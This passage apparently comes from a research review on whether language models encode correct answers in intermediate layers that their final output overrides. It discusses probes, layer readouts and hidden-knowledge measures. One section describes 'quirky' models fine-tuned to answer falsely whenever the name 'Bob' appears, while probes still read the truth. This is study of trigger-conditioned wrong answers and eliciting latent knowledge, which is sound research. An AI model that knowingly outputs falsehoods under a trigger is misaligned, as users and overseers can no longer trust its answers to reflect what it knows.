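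If that is correct, late layers can override a right answer that an earlier layer could only have taken from the passage. But the count includes right answers from any layer, so it doesn't show that one fixed layer would be more accurate than the final output. It also seems to cover only questions the model got wrong, which leaves out those where late layers corrected a wrong answer. Some of the last-layer switches could be changes in wording rather than in the answer, for example if the model begins its answer with "The".

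To repair the answers, Ma, Zhang and Nie infer a likely answer word from the context and cancel the part of each perceptron's output that lowers that word's score. They report more faithful answers on several benchmarks. This improvement doesn't confirm their explanation, because the correction is designed to raise the chosen word's score whether or not an earlier layer ranked it first.

Two other papers measure the context information in a hidden state by how much the state helps a simple trained predictor. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) finds that Llama models generally have more of this information in intermediate layers than in the final one. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) finds that the amount rises with depth, except for a dip in the last few layers of the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA.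 The papers differ on where the amount peaks, but both find much of the context information well before the final layer.

A model can also fail to use information it has located. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) trained probes to find where in a long prompt the relevant item was. On lists of key-value pairs, probe accuracy rose steadily and became perfect at layer 13. Items in the middle of the prompt took more layers to locate. However, these probes identify only the item's position, and a model can encode that position without having retrieved the answer.

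There is also no fixed layer at which the model switches from its prior to the context. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) looked for parts of a 26-layer Gemma model where an intervention consistently strengthened the remembered answer in three kinds of conflict. It found only one multilayer perceptron and six attention modules, and no whole layer. A layer may favour the prior on one kind of prompt and the context on another.

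None of these text experiments compares one fixed layer's accuracy with the final output's on questions where only the context is right. In the closest test, which used images, LLaVA-NeXT's layer 20 beat the final output when the photograph contradicted the model's default answer, though the centring of the margins may explain this.

A good experiment would ask each question with a true passage and with a false one. Half of the questions would be about facts that the model has wrong. The experiment would report accuracy in all four cases for the final output, the zero-shot answer and a layer chosen beforehand.

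### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

The strongest evidence that models encode answers they don't output comes from probes. This evidence tells us less about intermediate readouts, because probes are trained on labelled answers, an advantage the model's output doesn't have. If a probe on a middle layer beats the output, the reason may be that training rather than the layer. The fair comparison is with a probe on the last layer.

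Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Given "12 + 9 = 31", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. The researchers trained 96 such models on 12 datasets, starting from Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral models with up to 12 billion parameters.

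They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only and tested them on Bob's. Since the model's answers match the truth for Alice, a probe could learn either the truth or what the model is about to output. On Bob's prompts, the two differ. Middle-layer probes mostly kept tracking the truth, while probes on later layers behaved less predictably.

To choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, they took the earliest one that satisfied

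$$\text{AUC}_l - 0.5 \geq 0.95\,(\text{AUC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

on prompts like those used in training. If the best layer has an AUC of 0.95, for example, the rule takes the first layer above about 0.93.

The results are scored between a floor, the AUC of a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the AUC of one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best probe recovered 89 percent of the distance between the two. When it was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75 percent, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79, given an average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87.

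The last layer still contained the truth. A probe trained on that layer with the correct labels for Bob's prompts reached an AUC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. The middle layers have an advantage because a probe trained on Alice's prompts still works on Bob's, not because they contain more information.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) suggests why a probe trained on one kind of prompt would transfer best to another in the middle layers. It compares the directions that separate true from false statements with and without added context. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and most closely aligned in middle ones. In three of the four models, they moved apart again in later layers when the context contradicted what the model had learned.

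The quirky models support part of the override explanation, because the truth remains readable even in a layer where Bob's name has clearly taken effect. But the middle-layer result alone would also fit the late-context explanation, in which the name has not yet changed how the model judges the sum. The fine-tuning may also matter, since it rewarded the models for working out the truth in half of their contexts. The experiment also did not use a lens to read answers from the middle layers.

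### Ranking an answer without producing it

Without any context in the prompt, the question is simpler, because remembered facts are all the model has. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which it scores the correct one higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

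The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if a score from the hidden states gives a significantly higher average $K$ than every score from the outputs.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. For the internal score, they used a linear probe that reads the question together with a candidate answer, and chose its layer using separate questions. The external scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

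One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B had six candidate answers, two correct and four incorrect, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by the answer's probability put the correct answer higher in three pairs, ranking by the probability of "True" did so in five, and ranking by the probe's score did so in all eight.

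On average, $K$ was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best external score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A shifted threshold like the one Villuri and colleagues found can't explain this, because $K$ depends only on how the answers to a question rank.

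The probe's training could still explain some of this result, since the external scores involved no training. The result also doesn't show that middle layers are better than the last one, because it compares hidden states with output probabilities. The probe judges a supplied answer, which is easier than finding the correct one. When the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 generated answers, accuracy rose from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, but choosing the most probable answer already gave 22.3 percent.

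A better prompt may be enough to draw out some apparently hidden knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as known if the model can answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

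Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Even so, the model's ordinary output can reveal many facts that a single question misses, so a correct middle-layer readout doesn't show that the answer was available only inside the model.

### What another model could have predicted

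A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only be detecting how hard the question is. In that case, another model's hidden states should work just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness from hidden states computed on the question alone, taken either from that model or from a different one.

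On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. But the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong, with about 80 percent agreement on factual questions and 75 percent on mathematics, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict Llama's errors by predicting Gemma's.

The researchers therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They expressed the advantage as the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

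$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{other}}}$$

The advantage was about 5 percent on factual questions and was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. There was no advantage on mathematics.

The private signal is real but weak. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, Gemma's own states beat the best other model's by 0.034 in AUC on TriviaQA, which is 6.8 percent of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect one. These figures imply AUCs of about 0.53 and 0.50. Low scores are expected because these questions are the hardest to predict, but most of what such probes detect on ordinary test sets seems to be available from outside the model.

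The same check would be useful for *Inside-Out*. If a probe on another model's hidden states ranked the candidate answers equally well, the ranking would be weaker evidence of what the first model knows. The two studies measure different things, though, because predicting that an answer will be wrong doesn't require knowing the right one.

Ashuach and colleagues also measured the advantage at different depths. On factual questions, it was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layers 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the model. If late layers generally discarded a model's factual knowledge, we would expect the advantage to shrink there.
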